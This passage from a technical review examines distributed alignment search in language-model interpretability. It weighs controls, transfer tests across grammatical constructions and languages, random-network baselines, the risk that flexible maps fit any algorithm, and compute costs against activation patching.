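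The subtraction isn't entirely fair to DAS, however. A probe is trained on the class labels, which are the same in both tasks, so it finds much the same direction in each. Its control score only reflects how the network's existing preference between "dog" and "give" varies with the class, and the score is negative when that preference varies in the opposite direction to the control labels. On the author-and-senators task in the smallest model, the probe's score rises from 3.15 to 4.66 after the subtraction, so some of the control scores must be negative, possibly because "give" is a plural verb form and so isn't neutral in a task about agreement. In the largest model, subtracting the control raises the probe's average by about 0.4 points, a noticeable part of its 1.3-point lead.

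The subtraction also assumes that DAS relies on its fitting power as much in the real task as in the arbitrary one, which may penalize it too much. Whole-vector patching is another useful reference, because the pairs differ only in the target feature. DAS moves the odds much further than patching in the source's entire activation, which averages 1.40 in the 14-million model and 2.44 in the 31-million model, against 3.94 and 5.82 for DAS. Subtracting the control nearly closes the gap, to 1.84 against 1.58 in the smaller model and 2.75 against 2.63 in the larger one.

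The clearest warning is the result on a task the smallest model can't do. The model has to choose "ever" after a sentence beginning "No consultant" and "never" after one beginning "The consultant", and it gets 38% right, where guessing would get 50%. Whole-vector patching scores 0.10, as expected if the model makes almost no use of the negation. DAS scores 5.50, equivalent to changing the odds by a factor of about 245. Subtracting the control score leaves 1.13.

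### Following a feature from slot to slot

The sweep is more reliable for showing where a feature moves, since DAS and the probe largely agree on which token positions matter at each layer. For example, one task uses the sentence "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", after which "any" should be more likely than "some". In the one-billion-parameter model, the effect of the negation moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, then to "has" in the middle layers and "landed" in the late ones.

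This route changes during training. Early on, the model copies the feature almost directly to the output position, and later it moves the feature through intermediate positions. In a similar task with a missing object, the main verb becomes part of the route only after 10,000 training steps. A researcher comparing two checkpoints should repeat the sweep for each, because the best site for one may be poor for the other.

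### Moving a direction to another construction

A test on new sentences from the same template is easy to pass, because the words that distinguish base from source and the possible next words are the same as in training. A direction that merely separates "who" from "that" could do well.

In a stricter test, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025, *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*) search for the direction that controls whether the network expects an object or a full stop after a verb. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the usual place for an object after the verb stays empty, which linguists call a filler-gap dependency. After "I know that the man liked", an object such as "him" has to follow.

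The study covers seven constructions with such a gap. One is the cleft, as in "It was the boy that the man liked", which the templates pair with "It was clear that the man liked". A direction trained on "who" and "that" would not obviously separate "the boy" from "clear". If it still controls what the network predicts after the verb, that is much better evidence for a shared variable.

Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on sets of constructions with one left out, then tested them on all seven. They also varied whether the missing object was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), which shouldn't affect the grammar. They report the averages only in plots, but one can calculate the fitted values from their regression coefficients for the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. These values are log odds-ratios at the best layer for each position.

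| Test sentences | Filler ("who") | "the" | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained constructions, same kind of object | 4.04 | 3.97 | 2.99 | 11.55 |
| Trained constructions, other kind of object | 1.16 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 7.09 |
| New construction, same kind of object | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 10.83 |
| New construction, other kind of object | 0.54 | 1.83 | 0.95 | 6.77 |

In a new construction, the effect falls by half at the filler, but 94% of it remains at the verb, just before the predicted word. The directions evidently either become more general closer to the prediction or control the next word more directly.

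One of the study's control tasks tests whether the direction only pushes a full stop over an object. It uses verbs such as "ran" and "liked", which predict the same "." and "him" without any filler. If so, the direction should work there too, but its effect is significantly smaller at every position in the one-clause sentences. The other control, subject-verb agreement, also shows significantly less transfer.

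Surprisingly, at every position except "the", switching between persons and things within a familiar construction reduces transfer more than moving to a new construction does. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the lexical boost in psychology, where people reuse a sentence structure more readily if its words are repeated. A less abstract explanation is that the direction at the filler may partly encode the word "who" itself. Testing only on new sentences with the same filler would not have revealed this drop in transfer.

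The choice of layer adds some uncertainty because the study picks the best layer separately for each test set. The layer where a direction transfers best may therefore differ from the layer where it works best on the construction it was trained on.

Transfer between constructions isn't symmetric. When Boguraev and colleagues trained on one construction at a time, directions trained on frequent constructions tended to work well on others. Directions trained on rare constructions tended to transfer less well than directions from other constructions transferred to them. They suggest that the network learns a robust mechanism for common constructions and reuses it for rare ones. But restrictive relative clauses are the most common construction, with 504 examples in a sample of 16,622 sentences, and directions trained on them transfer poorly. They attribute such exceptions to linguistic differences,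 which is plausible, but with only seven constructions it is easy to find an explanation after seeing the results. Whatever the explanation, a failed transfer from one construction to another doesn't show that the reverse would fail.

Directions trained on one-clause sentences transfer less well to sentences with an additional clause, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They work up to "nurse", then lose much of their effect at "said" and recover slowly towards "liked". Boguraev and colleagues point out that nothing before "said" signals a second clause, so up to that point the network is processing the same kind of sentence. Matching positions by part of speech alone would pair the wrong sites, because "said" and "liked" are both verbs but only "liked" comes right before the gap.

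### Moving a direction to another language

Testing a direction in another language changes nearly all the words, including the ones the network has to predict. If a direction simply raises the probability of "are" relative to "is", there is no reason to expect it to raise the probability of the Italian "sono" relative to "è".

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, ran this test on fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They again used rank 1, 100 updates and batches of four. The three tasks are subject-verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and the missing object from the filler-gap study. Each task covers seven to thirteen languages because not every language has every feature; Chinese verbs, for example, don't mark number.

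Differences in word order prevent some sites from lining up across languages. In English, the network reads "I know what she saw" and must predict a full stop. In German, the verb comes last, so the network reads "Ich weiß, was sie" and must predict "sah". A search can intervene at the English verb because it is an input token, but not at the German verb, which is the token being predicted. The study therefore leaves out the verb position for German and Dutch and compares only the other five languages there. French causes a smaller problem because "que" and "il" can merge into "qu'il", which puts two template positions into one token. The study tests the interventions for both positions at that token.

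In all four models and at every position compared, directions trained on one language work significantly better on other languages than on the control tasks. Much as in English, the effect is strongest at early words in the early layers, passes through the words in the middle, and reaches the last position in the late layers. Transfer is stronger between languages with similar grammar, but belonging to the same language family makes a consistent difference only at some positions.

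The arbitrary-word control works differently here than in the earlier benchmark. It tests whether a direction trained on the real words also affects the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", rather than training DAS to produce them. This shows that the direction is fairly specific, but not how much a search could achieve by fitting alone. The transfer results partly make up for this, since fitting the English words wouldn't by itself affect the Italian ones.

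A direction might still match words with their translations instead of representing grammar. To test this, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues kept the same sentences but used other grammatical answers, such as "has" and "have" for "is" and "are". The agreement directions pass this test clearly. The evidence is weaker for missing objects. In all four models, transfer to the new answers at the filler isn't significantly stronger than the effect on arbitrary words. The authors attribute this to the small number of languages and the way they scale the scores.

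They also argue that a translation effect wouldn't depend on grammatical similarity. This is less convincing because, as they show, languages with similar grammar also share more tokens and related words. Their sample is too small to separate these influences.

### A drug-name direction that stops working

The ending of a drug's name often indicates its class, as "-cillin" does for antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, asked language models about invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and found that the models often described them as real members of the class their names suggested.

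The researchers then searched for a direction behind this behaviour in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Each pair contains two drug names with invented stems and the same real ending. For one name, the model prefers the definition that the ending suggests, and for the other it prefers the answer that no such drug exists. The swap is made at the last token of the name and is meant to transfer this preference. Training uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to compare the model's probabilities for four multiple-choice options with those for the source.

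The effect rises sharply from layer 2, peaks around layers 7 to 10 and collapses after layer 17. At the peak, one direction removes about 85% of the divergence but gives the source's top answer in only 45% of cases. Both can be true because the divergence falls steeply when an option's probability rises from almost zero to a moderate level, even if another option is still more likely.

The collapse doesn't mean that the model forgets the name after layer 17. Activation patching shows where the information has gone. Mo and colleagues took names that were invented from start to finish and patched in activations from matching names with a real ending. In the early layers this matters most at the last token of the name, and in the later layers at the last token of the prompt. They give exact figures for Meditron3, a medical model with a similar pattern:

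| Position | Layer with the largest effect | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the name | 4 | 0.176 |
| Tokens of the correct definition | 19 | 0.019 |
| Last token of the prompt | 25 | 0.273 |

Once attention heads have copied the information to the end of the prompt, changing it at the name no longer affects the answer. A search at the last token in the later layers might well find a working direction, but the DAS experiment covers only the name.

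Patching and the DAS search test slightly different variables, although the paper treats their agreement on the early layers as confirmation. Patching adds a real ending to a name that has none. The direction found by DAS carries something closer to whether the model represents the name as a real drug. It can't be carrying the drug's class, because both names in each DAS pair have the same ending.

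The direction seems stable. Layer 8 gave the best average over four seeds with different stems held out, and adding a large multiple of its direction turned 76% of rejected names into accepted ones. A difference-of-means direction did so for 30%, while a random direction and a DAS direction from layer 23 had almost no effect. Given the results on arbitrary words, the gap between DAS and difference-of-means may not mean that DAS found the better representation, since the study has no control for fitting power.

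### The case for a single direction

A fixed rank of 1 makes sites easy to compare. If the effect is larger at "has" than at "that", the reason can't be that one search used more dimensions. Probes and difference-of-means directions are also one-dimensional, so researchers can compare them fairly with DAS. A single direction that transfers across constructions or languages is stronger evidence of a shared representation than a large subspace that does, because a large subspace could contain a separate set of directions for each construction or language.

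A one-dimensional subspace has few parameters only in comparison with higher-rank subspaces. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, it has 4,095 free parameters, or about ten for each of the 400 training examples.

One direction can't represent most variables with many values. The differences between three unrelated values span two dimensions, so a swap along one line can separate them fully only if they happen to lie along it. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues mention Arabic, which has singular, dual (exactly two) and plural forms. A direction learned from English might move a word from singular to plural but work poorly for the dual. The drug study avoids the problem by using pairs with the same ending, which reduces hundreds of drug classes to a yes-or-no question.

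Even a yes-or-no variable can need more than one dimension, as in the small equality network. The weak transfer between "who" and "what" may be another example, if the network uses overlapping but different directions for missing persons and missing things. A search at rank 2 or 4, trained on both words and tested on a construction left out of training, would help settle this.

### How many pairs are enough?

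None of these four studies repeats the same search with different numbers of training pairs. The drug study doesn't use a small set, since it draws 1,024 new pairs in each of ten epochs. The most useful evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who recorded the effect of DAS on separate development sentences throughout training while choosing a learning rate. Training goes through the data only once, so each update uses four new examples, and the table converts updates into examples seen.

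| Parameters | Learning rate | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples | 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.001 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 14 million | 0.005 | 2.53 | 3.58 | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| 31 million | 0.001 | 1.09 | 2.83 | 3.64 | 3.83 |
| 31 million | 0.005 | 5.19 | 5.78 | 6.00 | 6.04 |
| 70 million | 0.001 | 2.25 | 4.69 | 5.42 | 5.57 |
| 70 million | 0.005 | 7.21 | 7.48 | 7.54 | 7.55 |

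At the higher learning rate, the searches on the three models reach 65%, 86% and 95% of their final scores after 100 examples. The search on the largest model approaches its final score fastest, although it has 511 free parameters and the search on the smallest model has 127. The last hundred examples add almost nothing to the scores.

The learning rate matters more than the data here. With the same 400 examples, the smallest model scores 1.63 at one rate and 3.91 at the other. Wu and colleagues used the lower rate for Alpaca, with a far larger training set. Someone who copied that rate for a small training set could easily conclude that the search needed more examples rather than a higher learning rate.

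These figures can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more updates, and the curves may flatten partly because the learning rate shrinks towards zero during training. The arbitrary-word control also isn't subtracted from the scores, so DAS may be learning to push the output quickly but learning to isolate the feature more slowly or not at all. A proper test would hold the site, rank and number of updates fixed, repeat a small set of examples as often as necessary, and measure both selectivity and transfer to a new construction.

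## Untrained networks: how much accuracy the search itself can produce

The arbitrary-word control shows how much DAS can fit inside a trained network, which already separates singular from plural. Running DAS on a network with random weights is a more basic check. The network can't do the task, so it has no learned variable to find, and any IIA above the baseline comes from the search and from structure that arose by chance.

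The baseline depends on how many answers the network can give. A random network is right about half the time when there are two possible answers, and almost never when the answer can be any token in the vocabulary.

### More neurons, more accidental structure

Geiger and colleagues ran this check on the equality task by training DAS on frozen networks with random weights, which got 50% of the answers right. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the width of the hidden layers. The search couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input.

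They conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. That is fair for small networks, including the trained ones with 16 and 32 neurons in their main experiment, so the search alone is unlikely to explain the perfect score in that experiment. The conclusion is too strong for wide networks, where the search changed their behaviour in the predicted way more often than chance.

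Width helps because each neuron in the first hidden layer takes a different random weighted sum of the input numbers and sets it to zero if it is negative. A weighted sum of enough such neurons can approximate almost any smooth function of the input, including the distance between w and x, so a very wide random layer has a direction that roughly tracks whether the two objects match. More neurons also mean more directions that affect the output. As in GPT-2's MLP, the search can combine a direction that tracks the match with one that affects the output.

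It is hard to say which language models are wide in this sense. A stream of 4,096 numbers is 256 times as wide as the equality network's input of 16 numbers, but a prompt contains far more than 16. The relevant quantity is probably how much the inputs vary, and in the price task only three amounts change from one prompt to the next.

### "Yes" and "no" from a random LLaMA

Wu and colleagues repeated their search on a LLaMA-7B model with random weights, whose accuracy on the price task was close to 0%. They searched only the first layer, at every token position. IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%.

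Nearly all of the 69% therefore comes from getting the model to answer "Yes" or "No" at all. At the sites that scored near 66%, the swap raised the probability of these words but didn't distinguish between them. The other three points may be due to chance. If this run used 1,000 test pairs, as the main experiment did, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the best score among a dozen tokens would typically be two or three points above the true value.

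Wu and colleagues could also train the search to make the random model produce "dog" and "give" instead of "Yes" and "No". The random model has no more connection to one pair of words than to the other, so we would expect this result if the search was exploiting accidental structure. They suspect that this happens more easily in very large models.

The learned subspaces then scored 0% on every robustness check from the main experiment, whereas peak IIA in Alpaca stayed between 0.83 and 0.95. A swap that has only learned to push a random model towards "Yes" and "No" will fail when the expected answers are "True" and "False". The failures with a new price bracket and an irrelevant opening sentence are more informative, because the swap no longer pushed the model towards "Yes" and "No" even though those were still the expected answers.

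Applying the rotation to a second random LLaMA also reduced IIA to 0%. This is weak evidence that the original subspace was an accident, because two networks trained separately from different random weights have unrelated axes, and even a good rotation for one would normally fail on the other.

### A map that contains the answers

Sutter and colleagues replace the rotation in DAS with an invertible map φ, which can bend the space of activations as well as turn it. They leave the rest of the procedure unchanged. The swap applies φ to both activations, replaces some coordinates of φ(h_base) with the same coordinates of φ(h_source), and applies φ⁻¹ to return to an ordinary activation. DAS is the special case where φ is a rotation.

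They prove that if φ can be any invertible map, every high-level model that solves the task can get a perfect IIA on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, there is some activation that produces each possible answer.
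- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights meet the second almost surely, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail for models with very large vocabularies, though earlier work suggests it usually holds in practice.

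In the proof, φ is effectively a lookup table. Suppose there are three inputs, and φ maps their activations to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. If the first coordinate stands for the variable, swapping it with input 1 as the base and input 3 as the source gives (3, 1).

No input produces (3, 1) by itself, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused activation. We can choose one for which the network gives the answer the high-level model predicts for this pair, and do the same for the other five mixed codes. Every swap then passes, but the predictions come from the person who built the table, and the network only has to turn each chosen activation into the chosen answer.

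The fifth condition is needed because of the three unmixed codes. If base and source are both input 1, the swap gives (1, 1), which φ⁻¹ maps back to the input's own activation for any φ. The network then gives its ordinary answer, and the swap passes only if that answer is correct. So the theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, and no choice of φ could make them pass these swaps. In practice this hardly affects IIA, because random sampling almost never pairs an input with itself.

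A rotation is much less able than an unrestricted φ to act as a lookup table. A thousand inputs form 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs, and an unrestricted φ can fit each pair separately. A rank-64 rotation in a residual stream of width 4,096 has 258,048 free parameters and must apply the same linear formula to every pair.

### What flexible maps reach in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent might never find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible residual networks as maps. Each layer of such a network splits its input vector into two halves, a and b, and computes

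a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(a′) from b′ recovers b, and subtracting F(b) from a′ then recovers a. The map is therefore invertible no matter how complicated F and G are. It becomes more flexible with more layers, or with wider F and G.

They tried these maps on the equality network and on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. For the Pythia models, they used the indirect object task, where the variable is again whether the repeated name came first. Only the two names in the sentence count as possible answers, so chance accuracy is about 50%.

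| Network | Can it do the task? | Hypothesis | Map | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality network, untrained, layer 1 | No | Both equalities | Non-linear | Over 80% |
| Equality network, trained, any layer | Yes | Both equalities | Non-linear | Nearly 100% |
| Equality network, trained, any layer | Yes | First object | Non-linear | About 50% |
| Pythia, all sizes, untrained | No | Order of names | Non-linear | About 100% |
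| Pythia, 31 and 70 million, trained | No | Order of names | Non-linear | Lower than untrained |
| Pythia, 410 million, trained | Yes | Order of names | Rotation | Nearly 100% |

The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers gets a nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before training begins. Maps with one or two layers reach a perfect IIA only later in training, while a rotation's IIA roughly follows the model's accuracy. So when the variable seems to appear during training depends on how flexible the map is.

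The theorem also covers the first-object hypothesis, so the failure to find the first object is an exception to the general pattern. With 1,280,000 training pairs, IIA stayed below 55% even on the training set. With 1,000 pairs, it exceeded 99% on the training set, evidently because the map could memorize that many pairs but not the larger set.

The equality network also makes the first object hard to recover. No two inputs in a sample of 1,280,000 had the same activation, so the information about the object is still there. But in the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two equality values were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs with different values, compared with about two times in the input itself. A map therefore has to magnify tiny differences to tell the objects apart. The claim that any algorithm fits any network is about what is possible, and the experiments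 support it for only some algorithms.

The trained equality network also shows that a flexible map can do part of the computation. At the last hidden layer, where linear swaps can't exceed 75% accuracy, the non-linear map scores nearly 100%. The linear readout can't combine the source's left equality with the base's right equality, so the inverse map φ⁻¹ must do it. The map therefore performs the last step of the hypothesised algorithm, and it would be wrong to attribute that step to the network.

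### Why held-out pairs can miss the problem

Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on held-out pairs. For the equality task, these contained new random vectors, so the map can't have reached 80% on an untrained network by memorising objects. The map is itself a neural network trained on the correct answers, so it can learn to compare two vectors. That comparison works on new vectors from the same distribution, even though the frozen network never learned it.

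A held-out test therefore detects a search that has memorised its training pairs, but not one that has learned to compute the variable or has assembled it from random neurons. Shuffling the predicted answers, as *Sanity Checks* did with BERT, has the same limitation. Shuffled answers follow no rule, so a search that can't fit them might still learn a real rule that the network doesn't compute.

Wider layers, higher ranks and more flexible maps all make this easier. A wider layer has more directions that happen to track the variable or affect the answer. A higher rank lets the swap use several of them together. Raising the rank stops helping at full rank, where every map reproduces the source's activation. A more flexible map can compute the variable even if no direction tracks it. In the trained equality network, one-layer maps scored higher when F and G were wider and when the swap covered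 more coordinates.

A different split of the data exposed the problem in the Pythia models, where IIA was low when the test sentences used names that didn't occur in training. To make an untrained model answer "Mary", the map has to encode which activations produce "Mary", and it can't have learned this from training data that doesn't include the name. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream doesn't have this limitation because it only changes which position the later heads copy from.

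### Many alignments for one network

Several explanations may pass the same test even if the network can do the task and the search adds no accuracy of its own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively.

Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Many combinations of simpler logical operations produce XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" uses different intermediate variables from "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas that a network of this depth could implement and tested two of them.

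For each formula, they tried every set of neurons as the location of each intermediate variable, with every way of reading a true or false value from those neurons. They found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each formula. They didn't use rotations, which could only have added alignments, since a set of neurons is one kind of subspace.

The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to about 3,700 as the number of neurons per hidden layer increased from two to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of perfect alignments, at least up to four operations, possibly because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each operation.

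These figures probably exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two alignments as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a variable that passes from the first layer to the second is in both places, so finding it twice is not a contradiction. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little added noise, so the swaps provide very little information. Two different formulas with perfect scores on one network are a more serious problem, because they give conflicting descriptions of what the network computes.

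More data wouldn't always help, as the three-neuron network from the GPT-2 dispute shows. It computes (x, 0, x) and outputs 2·h2 + h3. All of these swaps transfer the number perfectly for every possible pair of inputs:

| Part swapped | Rank | Activation for base 1 and source 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 1 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h2 and h3 | 2 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
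| h1 and h3 | 2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Everything | 3 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The third row illustrates that the data can't always determine the subspace, or even its rank. If the activations never differ along some direction, adding that direction to the subspace has no effect on any swap.

A perfect IIA therefore narrows the possible explanations at most to the combinations of algorithm and subspace that predict the same answers on the tested swaps. Testing more varied pairs can rule out some of these, but it can't separate explanations that agree on every possible pair. Separating those requires a different intervention, such as swapping h1 and h2 together, which showed that the second row's direction was misleading.

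Méloux and colleagues point out that whether this matters depends on the purpose. Any member of the class will do if the goal is only to predict or control the output, but understanding how the network computes its answer requires a reason to prefer one member. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one extra component.

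### Keeping the map linear

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only rotations, as ordinary DAS does. This rules out the lookup table and prevents the map from doing the non-linear part of the computation. For example, the 75% limit at the last hidden layer applies to every rotation and any weights, trained or not. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a rotation also distinguishes the untrained network from the trained one, which the eight-layer map can't do.

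But rotations don't remove the problem completely. They still gave above-baseline scores for the wide equality networks, the random LLaMA and the random MLP weights in GPT-2. In Pythia, a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues suggest the rotation may also partly learn the task.

With this restriction, the conclusion also depends on the network encoding the variable linearly. A search with rotations will miss a variable that is encoded non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks encode variables this way. They find the close match between the rotation's score and Pythia's accuracy intuitively persuasive, but say that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps for that reason. Researchers never agreed on a rule for the same choice with probes, where a more complex classifier extracts more information but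 may be learning the task itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to expect a linear representation.

### Demanding transfer

Transfer tests separated trained from untrained models most clearly. Subspaces from the random LLaMA failed every transfer test, and the non-linear maps failed on new names. A transfer test is most informative if passing it requires something only the trained network can do, such as copying an unfamiliar name or comparing a price with a new bound.

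High accuracy on new inputs shows that a subspace isn't tied to its training examples, but not that the network normally uses it. Every object in the equality test set was new, and the flexible map still scored over 80% on an untrained network. The misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP passed a similar test.

A failed transfer is also ambiguous. The grammatical directions trained on "who" lost much of their effect when tested on "what", although other evidence suggests that the two constructions share a mechanism. A researcher who rejected every subspace that failed a transfer test would reject real variables that the network represents slightly differently in different contexts.

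### Comparing hypotheses

One can compare the 0.86 with the score of a rival hypothesis at the same site, with the same rank and training. If the search inflates both scores by a similar amount, the difference between them is more trustworthy than either score alone. The Alpaca results, in which both boundary hypotheses clearly beat their rivals, are best read this way.

Some hypotheses are easier to fit than others. With the non-linear map, both equalities score nearly 100% on the trained network and the first object scores about 50%. The network still encodes the object, but the map lacks the capacity to extract it, so the low score is not evidence that the network has discarded the object. Testing both hypotheses on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the gap in accuracy exists before training.

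An untrained copy isn't a perfect reference either. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before, so subtracting the untrained score would give a negative result. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations may have bunched together in a few directions late in training. The untrained score can also be too low, because a trained network has learned many features that the search can exploit and a random one lacks. The arbitrary-word control covers that case because it uses the trained network.

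Comparing scores also can't help us choose between competing algorithms that score equally well. For example, both formulas for XOR have perfect alignments in the same network.

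## Compute cost against plain activation patching

One DAS run can take from a few times to several hundred times as much compute as whole-vector patching at the same site, depending mainly on the size of the training set. Testing a rival hypothesis or an untrained copy of the network means running the whole search again.

### Counting forward passes

To patch a whole vector, a researcher runs the network once on the source input and once on the base input with the source vector swapped in. A single source run provides the activations for every site, so patching N sites separately takes N + 1 forward passes per input pair.

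DAS needs the same two forward passes for each training example, plus a backward pass to compute how the loss changes with V. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, one for the gradients of the activations and one for those of the weights. DAS keeps the network's weights frozen and skips nearly all of the weight gradients, so each example takes at most about as much compute as three forward passes.

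Wu and colleagues went through 20,000 examples three times for each search on Alpaca, which comes to

20,000 × 3 × 3 = 180,000 forward passes

for one site and one seed. Patching 1,000 pairs at that site takes 2,000 passes, so a DAS run costs 90 times as much, or 270 times with their three seeds. The table extends the count to their sweep for one hypothesis, which covered seven layers and about a dozen tokens, or roughly 84 sites.

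| Work | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Patching, one site | 2,000 |
| Patching, 84 sites | 85,000 |
| Patching, the same tokens in all 32 layers | 385,000 |
| DAS, one site, one seed | 180,000 |
| DAS, one site, three seeds | 540,000 |
| DAS, 84 sites, three seeds | 45 million |

Patching every layer takes about as much compute as two DAS runs. The answers after a whole-vector swap also don't depend on the hypothesis, so a researcher can score one set of answers against any number of high-level models, while DAS requires a new training run for each one.

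The count of 180,000 is too high for efficient code, which can stop both the source pass and the backward pass when they reach the site. Together, these stops save one full pass at any layer, which lowers the total to 120,000.

The count also leaves out the final test and the evaluations during training, which add about 2%, and the work of keeping the matrix orthogonal. That work adds several multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices to each update, at about 0.14 trillion operations each. A forward pass over a batch of 64 prompts takes about 73 trillion operations, so even fifty multiplications would add less than a tenth of a pass. They may take more time than the operation count suggests if the code runs them at higher precision.

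The ratio of 90 is specific to these settings. In the grammar benchmark, Arora and colleagues trained for one epoch on 400 examples, which takes about 1,200 passes. That is only six times as many as patching their 100 test examples takes, so they could search every layer and position.

### Measured times

Each Alpaca run took about 1.5 hours on one A100 GPU, which works out at 33 forward passes per second. At that speed, patching 1,000 pairs at one site would take a minute.

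Wu and colleagues ran all their experiments in about two weeks on 16 GPUs. If the GPUs ran continuously, that is 5,376 GPU-hours, enough for about 3,600 runs. The main sweep over four hypotheses needs only about 1,000 runs, so most of the time presumably went on other experiments, failed runs and gaps between jobs. The grid of 4,800 runs described at the start would take 300 days on one A100.

Geiger and colleagues compared the running time of DAS with that of their brute-force search at a single layer. Brute-force search requires no training, so testing each window of neurons takes about as much compute as patching one site.

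| Task | Windows tested | Time for all windows | Time for DAS | Windows that take as long as one DAS run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 32 | 31 s | 502 s | about 520 |
| Word entailment in BERT | 5 | 198 s | 1,105 s | about 28 |

The values in the last column, which are calculated from the other columns, differ so much because the training sets differ in size. The equality search goes through 640,000 pairs up to ten times, while the BERT search goes through at most 24,000 pairs five times. The BERT time of 1,105 seconds, or over eighteen minutes, is uncertain because the same paper also reports that training converges in under ten minutes.

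Brute-force search takes less time than DAS only because it tests so few windows. Trying every set of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. The running time of DAS doesn't depend on the number of possible alignments.

A much smaller training set can be enough for the equality task. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) trained on 1,000 pairs and searched three layers at all sixteen ranks for both equalities. These 96 searches took 184 seconds on a laptop, and the best averaged 99.7% on held-out pairs. Their task may have been easier, because the network's inputs came from only 100 fixed objects, whereas the original test used new random vectors. Even so, most of the original 502 seconds was probably unnecessary.

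### Memory

Patching needs memory only for the network and the stored activations. DAS also stores the rotation, its gradient and the optimiser's two running averages, which are four matrices whose size grows with the square of the activation's width. Its backward pass also needs intermediate results from every layer above the site.

The table compares a full rotation with learning only k = 64 columns. The memory figures assume four bytes per number.

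| Site | Width d | Entries in a full rotation | Four copies | Entries at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token in Alpaca | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 0.3 GB | 262,144 |
| One token in BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model | 14,336 | 206 million | 3.3 GB | 917,504 |
| Ten joined tokens in Alpaca | 40,960 | 1.7 billion | 27 GB | 2.6 million |

Wu and colleagues judged the last rotation, which they round down to 1.6 billion, too large for an A100. The usual way of keeping a matrix orthogonal in PyTorch, which they used, computes a matrix exponential and stores extra copies along the way. They expected the rotation for a single token in BLOOM to be manageable if the model is split across several GPUs and the rotation is kept on one of them.

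At a fixed rank k, a search can learn only the k columns it swaps, as Mueller and colleagues do in MIB. This takes k × d numbers, instead of the d × d in a full rotation. Geiger and colleagues searched only one token of BERT because of the size of a full rotation. If a sentence pair had 100 tokens, their joined vector would have 76,800 numbers and a full rotation would have 5.9 billion entries, but 256 columns would need only about 20 million.

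Joining the activations of several tokens is also computationally feasible in a narrow model. Pîslar and colleagues joined the activations of all the tokens in a short sum in GPT-2 small, which gave a vector about as long as a single activation in Alpaca.

Boundless DAS can save memory this way only if its rank is limited, because its mask can otherwise cover any number of coordinates. With a limit of 128, it needs only 128 columns. The limit has to be high enough for the variable, and a search that ends at 128 may need a higher one.

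### Running fewer searches

The total compute for a sweep is the compute for one run multiplied by the number of layers, token positions, ranks and seeds tried, so halving any of these factors halves the total.

Searching every fifth layer, as in Alpaca, cuts the number of runs by nearly 80% but may miss a narrow site like the one in GPT-2 small. A second, finer sweep around the best layer takes little compute, but it won't help if the first sweep found nothing.

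Boundless DAS learns the subspace's rank, so one run replaces a separate run for each candidate rank. With ten candidates, this reduces compute tenfold, minus the compute needed to train a full rotation. The saving is much smaller for someone who would have tried only two or three ranks.

HyperDAS learns which tokens to swap, and one hypernetwork covers all the attributes of an entity type. It still needs a separate run for each layer, and each example takes more compute because the hypernetwork has to run too. Sun and colleagues also trained one hypernetwork for all five entity types, which saves four more runs. The shared hypernetwork did worse than the separate ones on cities and Nobel laureates, about the same on verbs and physical objects, and better on occupations.

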